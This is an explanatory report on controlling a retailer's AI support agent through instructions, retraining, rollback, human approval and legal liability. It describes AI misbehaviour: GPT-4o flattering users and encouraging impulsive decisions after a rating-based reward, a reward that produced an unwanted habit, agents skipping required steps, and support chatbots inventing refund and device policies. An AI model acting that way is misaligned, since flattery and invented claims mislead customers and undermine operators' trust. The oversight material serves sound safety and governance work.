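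Salesforce added scripted steps because written instructions were unreliable for some work, but it hasn't abandoned written instructions. A guide by Kharrat, a product director at the company, lists six levels of control, with written instructions second and Agent Script sixth. In another article, Salesforce describes adjusting its own agent's behaviour with a single sentence about serving the customer's interests while remembering that it works for Salesforce.

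The independent blog post *What the “Salesforce Capitulated on LLMs” crowd reveals about the chatbot fallacy* gives the most specific examples of failure. It reports that Vivint found its agent had not been sending satisfaction surveys despite clear instructions, and that other customers found models omitted steps when given more than eight directives. The post gives no failure rates, but sending surveys is still a good candidate for code because "send one after every conversation" is an exact rule that applies constantly and requires no judgement.

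### Retraining, or going back to an older model

Retraining can correct a habit that appears across many topics and persists despite clear instructions. The developer adjusts the model's weights using examples of good and bad answers, or a scoring system that rewards the good ones. The developer then has to test the new model on everything the old one could do. Some vendors let operators retrain a copy of a model, but the retailer would need many examples and would have to retrain again whenever the policy changed.

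Retraining can use examples to teach a model when a behaviour is appropriate, as it did with Mistral-7B in the experiment on feedback. It also lets a developer remove the cause of a habit, as OpenAI did when it removed the reward that led to the goblins.

Retraining can also introduce errors. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI described the problem in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

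OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, which it said would reduce much of the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The system prompt was useful because OpenAI could change it within hours, but the company did not treat that change as a sufficient fix. It published no figures for the effect of the prompt change alone, so outsiders can't tell how much flattery remained after it.

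OpenAI's tests before the release had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test specifically for flattery and released the update anyway.

Restoring an old model is much quicker than training a new one. The retailer can do it only if its vendor still offers the old version, and the old version may bring back errors that the current one fixed. The manager should find out whether the vendor allows this before she needs it, and use a written rule in the meantime.

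### Asking a person to approve

A human approval step pauses the agent before a sensitive action. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes a system that scans the code the agent has written to identify which tools it is about to use. If any of them needs approval, the agent waits until someone gives it. An operator can also make approval automatic, in which case the step remains but no person is involved.

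Users of Claude Code approve 93 per cent of its requests for permission, according to a March 2026 post on Anthropic's engineering blog that Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites. This doesn't by itself show that they are careless, because most of the requests may be harmless.

Suppose the retailer's agent makes 1,000 refund requests, of which 20 are forbidden. A perfect reviewer would approve 98 per cent of them. A reviewer who approved 93 per cent at random would let through about 19 of the 20 forbidden refunds and hold up about 69 legitimate ones, yet would look stricter because of the lower approval rate. The manager can measure how much protection a reviewer provides by slipping forbidden requests into a test queue and counting how many the reviewer stops.

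A reviewer who has approved fifty good requests in a row probably won't read the next one closely, so sending her fewer would help. At two minutes each, 1,000 refunds take 33 hours to review. If the code check settles the clear cases and leaves 60 doubtful ones, she needs two hours and has a reason to look at each. She should see the order record and the customer's own words and photographs, because an agent that has misunderstood a complaint will also summarise it wrongly.

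Customer approval is a different safeguard, which protects customers from changes they don't want. Tau²-bench requires agents to get a customer's agreement before changing an order, and in retail this requirement accounted for 84 per cent of the calls that Yu and colleagues' gate blocked. Customer approval doesn't protect the shop from a refund on day 45, because the customer will agree to it.

### Who is responsible for a wrong answer

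None of these remedies helps a customer who has already acted on a wrong answer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the 2024 case about the bereavement refund, the airline argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), and ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars in damages and fees.

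The airline also pointed out that the correct policy was elsewhere on its website. According to a legal commentary published by Mondaq, the tribunal saw no reason for the customer to have trusted that page more than the chatbot. So a company in the retailer's position shouldn't count on a correct returns article to excuse a chatbot's wrong promise.

*Moffatt* is too weak a basis for PYMNTS's conclusion that courts, regulators and insurers now agree that a company is responsible for its model's statements. As the commentary notes, it is a Canadian small claims tribunal's decision and doesn't bind US courts. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, which requires that the customer relied on the statement and lost something as a result. Jake Moffatt bought a ticket because of what the chatbot told him. The retailer's customer already owned the sofa when she asked about a refund on day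 45, so she might have a weaker claim of this kind, unless she then paid for a replacement. Other laws could still apply.

The commentary adds that a company may have to investigate an error, find out whether it affected other customers, and remedy any harm. A new written rule does none of this, so the manager would have to search past conversations for the same promise and contact the people who received it.

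In April 2025, a support bot for Cursor, a programming tool, told a developer about a new policy it had invented, which limited each subscription to one device. The claim spread on Reddit and Hacker News before Michael Truell, a co-founder of the company, denied it on Reddit. A check on tool calls wouldn't have helped, because the bot made the claim in a written reply and didn't need a tool. Correcting the bot's instructions wouldn't have corrected what people had already read, so the company had to deny the claim publicly.

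PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that a California law, AB 1609, will apply from 1 January 2027 to businesses with more than $500 million in revenue. Within 15 minutes, such a business must either put the customer through to a member of staff or arrange for someone to phone later, and it can be fined up to $5,000 for each violation. A button that contacts the support team without going through the model would be safer than a written rule telling the chatbot to transfer anyone who asks for a person. If the chatbot followed that rule 98 per cent of the time and 1,000 customers asked, 20 of them would get no transfer, and the fines could reach $100,000 if each case counted as a violation.
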